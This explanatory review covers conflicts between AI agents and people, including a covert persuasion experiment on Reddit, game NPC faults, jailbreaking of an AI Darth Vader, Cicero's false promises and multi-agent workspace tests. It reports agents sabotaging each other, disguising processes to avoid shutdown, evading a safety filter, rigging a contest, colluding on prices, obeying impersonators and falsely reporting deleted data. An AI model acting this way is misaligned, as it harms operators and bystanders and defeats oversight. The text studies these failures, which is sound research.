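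The anonymous researchers described the design in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned posts to one of three versions of the system. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received another model's guesses about the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the author's posting history. The third version was trained on comments that had earned deltas. The personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and those from the third version 9%, compared with about 3% for comments by people.

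Random assignment makes the comparison between the three versions fairly reliable, and that comparison shows almost no benefit from profiling the posts' authors. The comparison with people is weaker because human members choose which posts to answer and may write only a line or two, so a system built to persuade can easily beat their average. No journal has reviewed the results.

Members were angry that researchers had experimented on them without consent, and the moderators filed a complaint with the university. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment and that they had checked every comment for harm. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on posts from the same forum without publishing the replies there. That method deceives no one, although it can't measure whether the original poster changes their mind.

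In 2024 a faculty ethics committee advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. They later switched from general arguments to personalised ones without consulting the committee again. In one prompt, they falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. After the complaint, the university formally warned the lead researcher, but its ethics commission considered the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the findings. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal action. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish.

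The comments themselves caused no open conflict. They were mostly polite, some posters thanked the agents with a delta, and according to the draft, nobody on the forum suspected an AI. The conflict came from the decision to deploy the agents in secret, so a filter for rude or toxic language would not have prevented it. The researchers intended the deception but not the anger and loss of trust that followed, both of which they could have foreseen from the forum's rules.

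### Why the results disagree

Estimates of how much hostility there was on Moltbook differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

| Study | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | 17 days | Posts that a language model judged toxic, manipulative or malicious | 18.28% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 days | Posts with keywords hostile to humans | 0.47% |
| Brach and colleagues | 12 days | Posts with anger as the strongest emotion | 0.03% |
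| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | Comments that conflicted with the post they answered | 0.01% |

Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, classed about two-thirds of posts as neutral in tone. This is compatible with the much higher figure from 10a Labs, because a post written to steal a password can be calm in tone. Zhang and colleagues counted 74,138 mentions of conflict, but keyword counts are less reliable because agents can discuss conflict without having one. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at how each comment related to the post above it and found that 64.6% had no argumentative connection. This is the most relevant measure of whether agents quarrel, and it suggests that agents on Moltbook hardly engaged with each other enough to do so.

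The studies also disagree about whether agents influence each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents on Moltbook barely adapted to the agents they interacted with, whereas the Chirper.ai study attributes toxic behaviour largely to exposure. Both could be right, since an agent may match the tone of one post without changing its later behaviour. However, the Chirper.ai data can't separate this effect from how active agents are and which posts they choose to engage with.

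Field observation provides stronger evidence when a platform changes something at a known time. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date six changes. Rate limits and content filters changed agents' behaviour immediately, but agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until it became a step in the checklist. Other events could have coincided with a change, but the pattern suggests that a platform can influence thousands of agents by editing one file.

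Many of these studies lack a human comparison. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how Moltbook accounts describe themselves, names this as its most important gap. When Brach and colleagues trained a language model on Moltbook posts, its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 37% to 19%. Training it on the same amount of Reddit text instead lowered the score to 21%. Without that comparison, the drop could have been mistaken for an effect specific to agents' writing.

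Researchers also need accounts for which they know who or what controls the posting. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) could not verify that agents had written the posts he studied, and Li had no accounts confirmed as either human-prompted or autonomous. A researcher could register fifty agents, prompt half of them by hand, let the others post on their timers, and check how many the timing test classifies correctly.

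## Conflicts between artificial agents and players in games

A game's developer knows which characters a program controls and which rules they should follow. Many of these characters exist to oppose the player, so when a computer-controlled pirate destroys a player's ship, the game is usually working as planned. This *designed opposition* becomes an unintended conflict only if the character acts against players in a way its designers did not want, for example by firing a weapon that the game should not contain. A player who loses a ship often can't tell whether the designers intended the attack.

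### Weapons that nobody designed

In May 2016, Frontier released an update to its multiplayer space game Elite Dangerous that let players upgrade the parts of their ships. The update also gave upgrades to the ships of *non-player characters* (NPCs), which the game controls, and made the higher-ranked NPC pilots harder to beat. Some NPC ships then began firing powerful weapons at impossible speeds. PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* describes the AI as building new weapons of mass destruction.

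The NPCs had not actually built anything. Mark Allen, a Frontier programmer, explained the cause in a post that a player copied into the forum thread *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* (2016). Each weapon has a block of 40 to 50 values, such as its range and rate of fire. The code finds this block through a *pointer*, a stored address. Before the update, the pointer led to ready-made data for the weapon. To make upgrades possible, Allen allowed it to also lead to data that the game assembled from a standard weapon and a set of modifications.

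This change caused the fault because of how Elite runs its NPCs. Players' computers control the NPCs, and one computer can hand an NPC over to another, for example when the NPC moves out of a player's range. During some handovers, the pointer switched to a different weapon's data. The code that decides how to fire might then treat a railgun as a slugshot, which fires 12 shots at a time, while the code that produces the shots still treated it as a railgun. The ship therefore fired 12 railgun shots. The game's automatic checks missed the error because the data was valid, although it belonged to another weapon.

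The extra shots were either a harmless visual effect or, more rarely, real, depending on which computer had the fault. The same combat rules apply to players, but a player's ship never moves to another computer, so only NPCs gained these weapons. In Frontier's forum thread *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*, one player reports that another was hit twice in a row and could not afford to replace the ship both times. A reply says that Frontier's support staff would refund the in-game money.

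Frontier first removed almost all upgrades from NPC ships, which it could do on its servers within a day. This made the fault rarer, because it occurred more often when more modified weapons were in play. The change also let the developers see how hard the pilots were to beat without upgrades. A later patch fixed the pointer.

The complaints about unfair NPCs had several causes. Frontier had wanted tougher opponents but admitted it had missed the right balance. The hybrid weapons were a bug. Some NPCs also attacked players for no obvious reason, and the patch stopped one type of attack on players allied with the same superpower. Frontier asked players to report strange weapons and unprovoked attacks in separate threads, since it could not have worked out what to repair from general complaints about difficulty.

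Players who tested the update before its release fought many NPCs without noticing the fault. It is unclear whether they missed it or a last-minute change introduced it. A volunteer forum moderator inferred from Allen's explanation that the fault could not occur in solo play, where no second computer can take over, so a test with one player would not have found it.

### A disease spread by pets and shopkeepers

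On 13 September 2005, Blizzard opened an area in its online fantasy game World of Warcraft where groups of strong players could fight a winged serpent called Hakkar. During the fight, players caught Corrupted Blood, a disease that drained their health and spread to anyone nearby. Blizzard meant the disease to make only this fight harder, but within hours it had reached the game's capital cities, where it killed weaker characters almost at once.

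Players in *World of Warcraft* can dismiss their animal helpers, called pets, and call them back later. Many dismissed infected pets to save them, because the game heavily penalised a pet's death. Two Blizzard engineers explain in PC Gamer's *How Blizzard coped with World of Warcraft's blood plague* that the designers forgot to clear the disease from dismissed pets. The game stored each pet with its infection, and no code checked for it when the owner teleported to a city and called the pet back.

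*The untapped potential of virtual game worlds* (Lofgren and Fefferman, 2007) describes other features that kept the outbreak going. Blizzard had made shopkeepers and soldiers very powerful so that players couldn't bully them. These NPCs therefore survived the disease and passed it on. Healers revived weaker characters, who caught it again. Lofgren and Fefferman estimate that each carrier in a capital city infected about 100 others an hour, although they knew only a few of the disease's properties.

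This was a combined effect, since no individual pet or shopkeeper opposed anyone. It became partly deliberate when some players began to infect themselves and teleport from city to city to spread the disease.

Blizzard tried to quarantine infected players, but it couldn't seal off areas and some players probably resisted. Lofgren and Fefferman write that resetting the servers ended the outbreak, but by the engineers' account, it took nearly a month before an update made pets immune. The engineers could either search every pet on every server or add a check each time a player called one.

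Fefferman asked Blizzard to preserve data from the outbreak. According to Science News' *Virtual Worlds, Real Science*, the company replied that it was worried about fixing the bug, not about logging data for her. So the two researchers had to rely on observation, websites and interviews with players. Their claim that pets spread the disease more than infected players did comes from players' accounts, though the engineers also blame the pets.

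### Bots that gather resources

A bot can also harm other players by doing a permitted task for too long. Suppose 50 players each dig 20 units of ore an hour for two hours a day, for a total of 2,000 units. Five bots digging at the same speed around the clock add another 2,400. If demand stays the same, the price of ore falls, and people who dig by hand earn less for the same work.

People who run bots to collect ore in multiplayer games want the ore, or the money it brings, and gain nothing from other players' losses. The harm to those players is therefore unintended, even though most such games forbid these bots and the operators know they are cheating. Tsvetkova and colleagues list cheating bots in multiplayer games among the competitive systems in which machines can reduce human activity.

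### Characters that run on language models

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader character to its shooting game Fortnite that players could recruit to their squad and talk to. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model generated his replies, and he spoke in a synthetic version of the late actor James Earl Jones's voice. Epic had added instructions and filters to prevent offensive replies.

PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that the character went live at 7 a.m. Eastern time and that by 8:30 people were sharing a clip of a streamer getting him to swear. Forty minutes later, another clip showed him using a homophobic slur after the player seems to have asked him for British slang for cigarettes. Epic announced a fix for the swearing at 11:19. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* reports that Epic later said it had made the fix within 30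 minutes of the swearing, so it may have announced the fix some time after making it.

PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) reports that Vader swore at players. In a streamer's clip, however, he repeated her swear word while telling her off for using it, and her squad laughed. The filter failed to block the word, but the character was not abusing her.

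This makes the Vader incident a weak example of an agent acting against players. The players were trying to make Vader misbehave, as Tay's users had done with Tay nine years earlier. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite evidence that small groups are even more likely than individuals to bully robots, and Vader often spoke to a squad. Any harm might have been to others who heard the slur without having prompted it.

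Under one unusual Epic safeguard, Vader eventually leaves the squad if a player keeps trying to make him break the rules, according to an Epic spokesperson in Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. The player cannot recruit him again in that session. In the escalation formula, this reduces the character's response to hostility to zero, but it doesn't stop a trick that works on the first attempt.

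In April 2026, Epic gave people who build games inside Fortnite a tool for making AI-voiced characters. The characters can remember what players did, open gates and change the game's difficulty, as Outlook Respawn reports in *Epic Launches AI Voice NPCs & Disney Shooter in Fortnite UEFN* (2026). Epic forbids characters that offer medical advice or romance, and permanently bans people who try to bypass its filters. A failure could now affect what happens to players as well as what they hear, and many more people write the characters' instructions.

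The shooting game PUBG has tested an AI teammate called Ella. In PCGamesN's *PUBG's new AI teammate is somehow more useless than my friends*, the reviewer asked Ella to shoot an enemy it had just marked on the map, and Ella replied that no enemies were in sight. Ella also reported that a supply crate was gone when it was still there. An enemy shot the reviewer as he approached the crate, while Ella looked on. Ella and the reviewer had the same goal, so this was miscoordination, though a teammate's false report can do as much harm as an enemy's attack. One reviewer's session can't show how often this happens.

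Players could also come into conflict with developers who change characters they have become attached to. PC Gamer's *Judging by the GPT-4o situation, game developers will have a big problem* predicts such conflicts, based on users' distress when OpenAI retired a chatbot model. The only game incident it describes involves a player deceiving an AI character, not a developer changing one. In Where Winds Meet, the player persuaded the character that it had fathered a child, demanded child support and then told it that the child had died.

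### When players know that a partner is a bot

Incidents show how a particular conflict arose, but experiments can show whether people behave differently because they are dealing with a machine. In the 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues described earlier, about 700 people played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game of trust and betrayal. Bots drew more cooperation than people did, but only until participants learned that they faced a bot. The researchers misled some participants about whether their partner was a bot or a person, which allowed them to separate the effect of the bot's behaviour from the effect of the label.

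Participants who thought they faced a bot cooperated less, and this bias persisted even as the bot kept showing it was willing to cooperate. The bot label alone made both sides worse off, which is a problem for rules that require bots to identify themselves.

Disclosure does not always have this drawback. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people and arranged them in 230 networks of 20 positions. Each player had to choose a colour different from their neighbours' and could see only those neighbours. In most networks, bots took three of the positions.

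A group can get stuck in this game even when everyone plays sensibly. For example, four players in a row, A, B, C and D, might choose red, green, green and red when only two colours are available. B and C clash, but neither gains by switching to red, because B would then clash with A, and C with D. If B is a bot that sometimes picks a colour at random, however, it will eventually switch to red. A then switches to green to avoid B, and the row becomes green, red, green, red, which solves the puzzle.

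The bots helped most when they chose at random 10% of the time and occupied well-connected positions. They cut the median time to a solution by 55.6% and also reduced clashes between people who had no direct contact with a bot. Tsvetkova and colleagues note that the bots helped even when participants knew the bots were machines.

The review describes another disclosed bot that succeeded. Cooperation rose when it suggested adding links between cooperative players and removing links to those who exploited others. One plausible reason for the difference is that a player in the prisoner's dilemma risks a loss by trusting the partner, while a player in the colour game only has to react to the colours they see.

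### Partners trained with copies of themselves

In the game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen and must deliver as many meals as possible. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They trained some agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself, and others with a model that imitated recorded human play. They then paired both types of agent with people in five kitchens.

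The self-play agents did extremely well when paired with their copies but much worse with people. Agents that had trained with the imitation of a human generally did better with real ones. Self-play produces habits that work only if the partner has them too. Suppose both copies have learned to walk clockwise around a central counter. A person who walks anticlockwise will meet the agent head-on, and the agent may keep waiting for its partner to do what the copy always did, leaving both stuck even though they share the goal of delivering the soup.

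Later work shows that agents can learn flexibility without data from people. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with many different partners, including earlier, less skilful versions of those partners. People scored higher with this agent than with a self-play agent and preferred it. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha and colleagues (2025) kept a single training partner but varied the kitchen. Their agents also worked better with people than the alternatives did. In both studies, variety in training seems to have kept the agent from relying on one partner's habits in one place.

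This work suggests that imitating people and adapting to them are different skills. In the group-formation game described earlier, bots trained on human behaviour made mixed groups worse, which Tsvetkova and colleagues attribute to the bots' slower adaptation. Carroll and colleagues used their imitation of a human only as a practice partner for the agent that would play with people.

### Did Cicero deceive its opponents?

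Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Agreements are not binding, and the rules allow players to lie. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) presented Cicero, a Meta program that negotiates in ordinary language. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

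Cicero predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations, then plans its own. Its language model writes messages to fit the plan, and filters remove those that make no sense or would harm its position. Meta wanted the messages to be largely honest and reported that they were. But Cicero revises its plan during the game, so it can still break a promise that matched an earlier plan.

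Park and colleagues (2024) dispute this account in *AI deception*. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone entered that area, and told Germany that England believed this. A change of plan doesn't easily explain the promise, because Cicero had already made the agreement with Germany. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

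The North Sea message is strong evidence that Cicero sent false assurances, whatever Meta intended. It is weaker evidence of a general tendency to deceive, because Park and colleagues selected it from many exchanges. A fair estimate of that tendency would require comparing every promise in the 40 games with Cicero's plan at the time. Cicero's remark about a girlfriend gave it no military advantage and probably copied what human players write when they have been away.

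An agent can send false messages without being good at deceiving people. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games between people and Cicero. They found that Cicero won through strong tactics but had difficulty with both deception and persuasion.

Diplomacy players accept that others may lie to them, so broken promises are part of the conflict the game is designed to create. If Meta wanted its program to play honestly, however, the program's broken promises were still unintended in the sense used here. The rules allow lies about alliances but do not clearly cover a program's claim to have a girlfriend.

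### From games to social media

The Overcooked result applies most directly to social media, because developers can easily test an agent against copies of itself before giving it an account. If the copies share habits, developers who rely on this test will overestimate how well the agent gets along with people. The disclosure result may also apply, since users must often decide whether to trust a stranger. But the participants played for small sums and had no reputation to protect. A user who discovers an undisclosed bot may react far more angrily, as members of r/changemyview did.

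The colour game is a poor model of a social network. Its players all wanted the same outcome, and the program could detect a solution. People arguing about politics have no common solution, and a bot that posted at random would only add irrelevant posts.

In the Elite Dangerous bug, a ship carried faulty data from one computer to another, and in the World of Warcraft bug, a pet carried a disease from a battle to a city. An OpenClaw agent similarly carries its saved notes between sites, so a developer who tests it on each site separately could miss a conflict that starts on one and surfaces on another. Developers could test for this by exposing the agent to hostile posts on a mock forum, then having it submit code to a mock project and counting any attacks on the reviewer.

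Harm from agents is much harder to undo outside games. Frontier could refund in-game money and Blizzard could reset its servers because each company controlled the world where the harm happened. GitHub can delete an agent's post about a maintainer, but it cannot remove copies on other sites or change what readers already believe about him.

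## Controlled experiments on agents in shared workspaces

In a shared workspace, such as a server or a code repository, several agents can change the same files. Researchers who build a workspace for an experiment know what instructions each agent received, which outsiders could not establish in the matplotlib case. Three studies from 2026 ran such experiments, but only *Agents of Chaos* put people in the workspace.

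### Three agents, one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a conflict that the agents could not resolve by doing their jobs well. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and instructed them all to rewrite a Python program that ran on a fourth machine. One had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. At first, none had any information about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

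An agent in this position finds its work overwritten and a version in another language running instead. Every model tested soon treated this as deliberate obstruction. The agents began to protect their own work and sabotage each other's. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly shut down each other's programs, and planted self-copying malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four types. In *force*, one agent locked the others out. In *passivity*, all but one gave up. In a *truce*, all three agreed to a resolution. The remaining episodes were *not settled*.

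Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or about 118 out of 120. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, while most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were among the dozens never settled. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells code-checking software, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6's episodes and 60% of Opus 4.6's ended by force, a difference of about one episode. Anthropic's text doesn't give these two figures, so Hyrax probably read them off a chart.

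The truce figure classifies episodes by how they ended, so it includes some in which Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, first locked the other agents out, then reversed this and made peace. A person using one of those agents' accounts would have lost access in the meantime. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and may use force sooner.

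In many of the truces, the agents removed their malicious code, apologised for it in notes, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a contest to compare how well the program performed in each language. The Rust agent's written reasoning shows that it chose measures that would look neutral but probably favour Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and abandoned their assignments.

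*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, objects that this kind of truce failed two of the three people who gave the instructions. Those people, who would be operators in the sense used here, are imaginary, since the researchers wrote all three assignments. Two of them were bound to lose because the assignments were incompatible. A better objection is that the agents chose the losers, in a contest that one agent had skewed, when they could have asked a person.

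It is unclear what the agents would have told their operators. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs claims in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* that they did not report their malicious actions afterwards. This claim isn't in Anthropic's account, which doesn't describe anyone the agents had to report to. The apologies and requests for help suggest that at least some agents left a record an operator could have read.

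Anthropic suspects two causes. One is that the older models repeatedly failed to consider what goals the other agents might have, and kept using their own instructions to justify escalating. The other is that developers want agents to complete long tasks unsupervised but also to stop and ask when a situation is ambiguous, and it is hard to build an agent that does both.

Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment compared models and did not test causes. Its agents had incompatible assignments, enough access to lock each other out, and no initial knowledge of each other. Changing one of these conditions at a time would show which matters most. Another of Anthropic's tests suggests that sharing a workspace is not enough to cause conflict. In that test, 45 agents with a common forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and reviewed each other's findings. Those running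 on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately, though they used about four times as much computation and searched more widely. The agents sharing the forum all had the same goal, and none depended on another's work.

### Harm without a hostile aim

Agents can also ruin a shared system without trying to stop each other. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up background programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted 117 jobs.

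A single such program, asking 30 times a second, makes 108,000 requests an hour, so ten of them would reach 2.4 million in a little over two hours. Asking that often is an easy way to get the next free place if everyone else asks once a minute. Once every agent does it, nobody gains an advantage and the requests clog the system. No person took part in the test, but anyone waiting for a job on the same system would have been stuck behind the programs. Anthropic gives these numbers for one run, which may have been extreme.

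Anthropic attributes such failures to how alike the agents are. Copies of one model with similar instructions tend to choose the same action, so many agents can make the same bad choice at once. In another test, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave the same name to their *branch*, a separate line of work on the code. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would.

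Agents that coordinate poorly could also create a lot of work for reviewers. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. The largest groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed code changes), respectively, but few made it into the game. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them. On a project like matplotlib, volunteers would have had to sort through all these pull requests. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this problem mainly by working on separate files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

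Naming one agent as chief executive made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* notes that the role was only described in a prompt and gave the agent no power to cancel work or control a budget.

In a pricing test, any harm would have fallen on customers. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also calls collusion. But matching prices don't prove collusion, because sellers with identical costs also arrive at identical prices when they compete fully, undercutting each other until the price is close to cost. To tell collusion from competition, readers would need to know how far above the wholesale price the agents stayed, which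 Anthropic's text doesn't report.

### Agents among strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers interacted with six AI agents, sometimes as ordinary correspondents and sometimes as attackers, for example by impersonating someone or trying to exhaust an agent's resources. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had file storage and access to the chat service Discord, which it used to talk to its owner and, in some cases, to other people and agents. The agents also managed email accounts, answering routine messages themselves and passing suspicious ones to their owners. Shapira and colleagues date the study to 2 to 22 February 2026.

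Shapira and colleagues call the person who sets up and controls an agent its *owner*, and anyone else who deals with it a *non-owner*. The terms correspond roughly to operator and user. Several of their eleven case studies of failures concern whom an agent should obey. Agents followed instructions from non-owners and disclosed sensitive information. A name displayed in a chat doesn't prove that someone has authority over an agent, and in one case a person posed as an agent's owner.

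Anthropic tested a related weakness by having an agent choose routes based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could have identified the liar by comparing reports. When the scout lied often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Comparing reports can expose a lie about a road, but it helps less when someone falsely claims to be the owner, because somebody has to verify the account.

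In other failures, agents responded disproportionately. In one case, someone presented a conflict to an agent as a matter of confidentiality. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client, without reliably checking that the information was gone. Agents also reported deleting confidential data that remained accessible, so an operator who relied on their reports would not know that anything was wrong.

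The remaining cases include agents caught in wasteful loops, an overloaded service and libellous claims that agents shared with each other. The libel case most closely resembles the attack on Shambaugh, but it comes from a study in which many participants were trying to provoke failures.

Shapira and colleagues place their agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. An agent at this level can complete defined tasks by itself, such as sending an email or running a command. At level 3, it would also recognise when a task exceeded its abilities and hand control to a person. The agents in the study had extensive access to their machines but could not reliably tell when to hand over control.

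The study also describes five attempts to cause trouble that failed:

- Agents identified a broadcast message containing planted instructions as a violation of policy.
- An agent refused to help forge the sender of an email.
- An agent kept to the approved interface and did not alter data files directly.
- An agent rejected an attempt at manipulation.
- Agents consulted each other about a suspicious request to look through their configuration files.

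The last example shows that communication between agents can protect them, although in other cases it spread unsafe practices.

### Failures in simulated teams and markets

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 ways a group of agents can fail. The experiments involved no people. The University of Notre Dame led the study, which Microsoft Research lists as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*.

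Each test is a simulation with fixed rules, and a measure the agents cannot control determines whether the failure occurred. The researchers ran every condition several times. They kept the agents' roles, prompts and objectives the same and changed one feature of the interaction, such as who could talk to whom or whether one agent had special authority. They could therefore attribute a change in the result to that feature, which is not possible with Anthropic's server test.

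In one simulation, agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to guarantee a place in the queue. Some agents repeatedly captured the cheap supply, and pairs of agents could favour each other while delaying the rest. The others had to wait, pay more or leave jobs unfinished. The researchers varied the fee to see how it affected this behaviour. In other simulations, sellers came to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and agents early in a chain of work had an incentive to withhold or distort information that later agents needed.

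Groups also tended to follow the majority or an apparent authority against the evidence. Groups could adopt the majority view even when the agent moderating the discussion initially opposed it. When the researchers marked one agent as an authority, later agents abandoned plans that met the required standards in favour of its view.

Anthropic found something similar when it gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they shared favoured the wrong option and the facts that only one agent had pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. A platform that used a panel of agents to judge appeals might have the same problem, because a user's explanation can be the only fact that contradicts the rest.

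Fixed roles made agents less likely to ask for clarification. When their instructions were ambiguous or out of date, they often carried on with their own part of the work. Agents followed clear instructions well and adapted to very vague ones. They did worst with moderately ambiguous instructions, where their attempts to adapt clashed with their assigned roles.

Huang and colleagues also tried telling agents to behave fairly or avoid collusion. These instructions were often not enough when agents still benefited from breaking them and nothing in the environment enforced them. In stalled negotiations, an agent that only summarised the discussion could not break the deadlock. Huang and colleagues recommend building constraints into the environment, for example through audits, enforced fairness rules or incentives for honest reporting.

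They describe the failures as frequent. However, they designed each task to make a particular failure possible, and in the competitive tasks the failure was often profitable.

### From rival agents to people

Most of these experiments tested how agents treat each other, so any harm to users has to be inferred.

| Test | People present | Who could suffer on a real platform |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shared server | None; the operators were imaginary | Operators, human colleagues with accounts, and users of the program |
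| Anthropic's job queue | None | Anyone waiting for a job |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Twenty researchers | Owners, and people whose information an agent holds |
| Huang and colleagues' simulations | None | Customers, and people whose work is delayed |

Anthropic's agents might well have treated a person the way they treated each other. They inferred hostility from what happened to their work, and a human colleague who installed a different version of the program would have left much the same traces. One agent running on Mythos Preview considered revoking the others' access but noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", so it had not ruled out that the accounts belonged to people.

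*Agents of Chaos* suggests a different danger, which is that agents will obey the wrong person. This was a common failure when people addressed the agents directly, rather than the agents fighting with them. An agent might therefore stop sabotaging a colleague who sent it a message, but the colleague would first have to discover that an agent was responsible. A message may also fail to prevent conflict, as when MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh even though he had answered its request openly.

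A fight between agents can harm bystanders without any hostility towards them. If three agents keep replacing the program behind a website, visitors may find the site broken even if none of the agents ever deals with them. This is the most direct way for such a fight to harm users. The UK AI Security Institute's test harmed an outsider differently, by letting an agent contact a real maintainer.

Anthropic could test the inference by replacing one of the three agents with a human developer and counting how often the other two locked that person out. It could also run a simulated website on the shared server and record how long visitors could not use it.

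### Are the conflicts too contrived?

*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that Anthropic's server test is closer to a stress test than to normal use. The researchers gave the agents both incompatible assignments and the administrator rights that made sabotage possible, and the two rarely occur together. The results can therefore show how conflicts develop but not how often they begin. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, told TechRadar that conflict is a foreseeable outcome of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act.

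Anthropic partly answers this in its account, saying that a behaviour observed in real-world deployment inspired the test, but it doesn't describe that behaviour or say how often it occurred. The test's real-world origin supports the claim that something like the experiment can happen outside a laboratory, but it doesn't support using the percentages as estimates for real systems.

Better evidence comes from an accidental conflict that Anthropic described when it released Mythos 5. Agents were solving mathematics problems independently, but a fault sometimes started them in the same directory, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many shut down the agents sharing these resources and disguised their own processes to avoid being shut down. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was stopping them and changed their vocabulary to get past it. Nobody had given these agents incompatible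 assignments. Anthropic had seen only one instance, and it is unclear whether this behaviour inspired the server test.

Artificial conditions can also make agents look better behaved than they are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model recognises at significant rates that it is being tested, or reasons about how it will be graded, sometimes without showing this in its written reasoning. A model that recognises that a dispute is artificial may be more likely to agree to a truce, so the 98% truce rate could overstate its restraint. Anthropic also found that the model sometimes takes destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, even when its internal activity shows that it represents them as transgressive. In such cases, correcting a misunderstanding about the other agents may not be enough to prevent sabotage.

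To estimate how often such fights happen on real platforms, researchers would need to know how often agents with incompatible aims meet on one system, how often they have enough access to sabotage each other, and how often they then do so. The server test measures only the last of these. Suppose that one session in 10,000 brings such agents together, and that one in ten of those sessions gives them administrator rights. If the agents then sabotage each other 60% of the time, as the older models did, there would be six fights per million sessions. Most operators would never see one, but a service with five million sessions a day would have about 30 daily.

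## Simulating agents and users before deployment

A platform can test feeds and agents on a simulated population before trying them on real users, because some versions would start fights. Agent-based models, whose actors follow simple rules, are good at showing how one hostile post leads to many. Generative simulations, whose actors are language models, look much more lifelike, but researchers disagree about whether they are any more accurate.

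### Building a model of a platform

The method goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed in 1971 that households with only a mild preference for similar neighbours can end up in segregated districts. To model a social network, a researcher creates *actors* representing users and agents. Each actor has a *state*, such as an irritation score from 0 to 10. *Rules* determine how an actor responds. For example, an actor with a score above 7 answers a hostile post with a hostile reply, and each hostile reply it receives adds 1 to its score. A *network* records who follows whom, and a *feed* determines which posts each actor sees.

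The program then runs in steps. In each step, the feed delivers posts, the rules produce replies and the scores change. After perhaps 100 steps, the researcher measures an outcome, such as the number of hostile posts, then changes one setting and starts again. If hostility doubles when the feed shows ten posts instead of five, feed size is the cause within the model but may not be on the real platform. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that different rules can produce the same pattern.

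### How one hostile post becomes many

An even simpler model leaves out the network and the scores. Suppose each hostile post draws m replies and a share q of them is hostile. Each hostile post then leads to m·q hostile posts in the next round. With m = 4 and q = 0.2, this ratio is 0.8, so one post leads on average to 0.8 hostile posts, then 0.64, then 0.512. The expected total, including the first post, is

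1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

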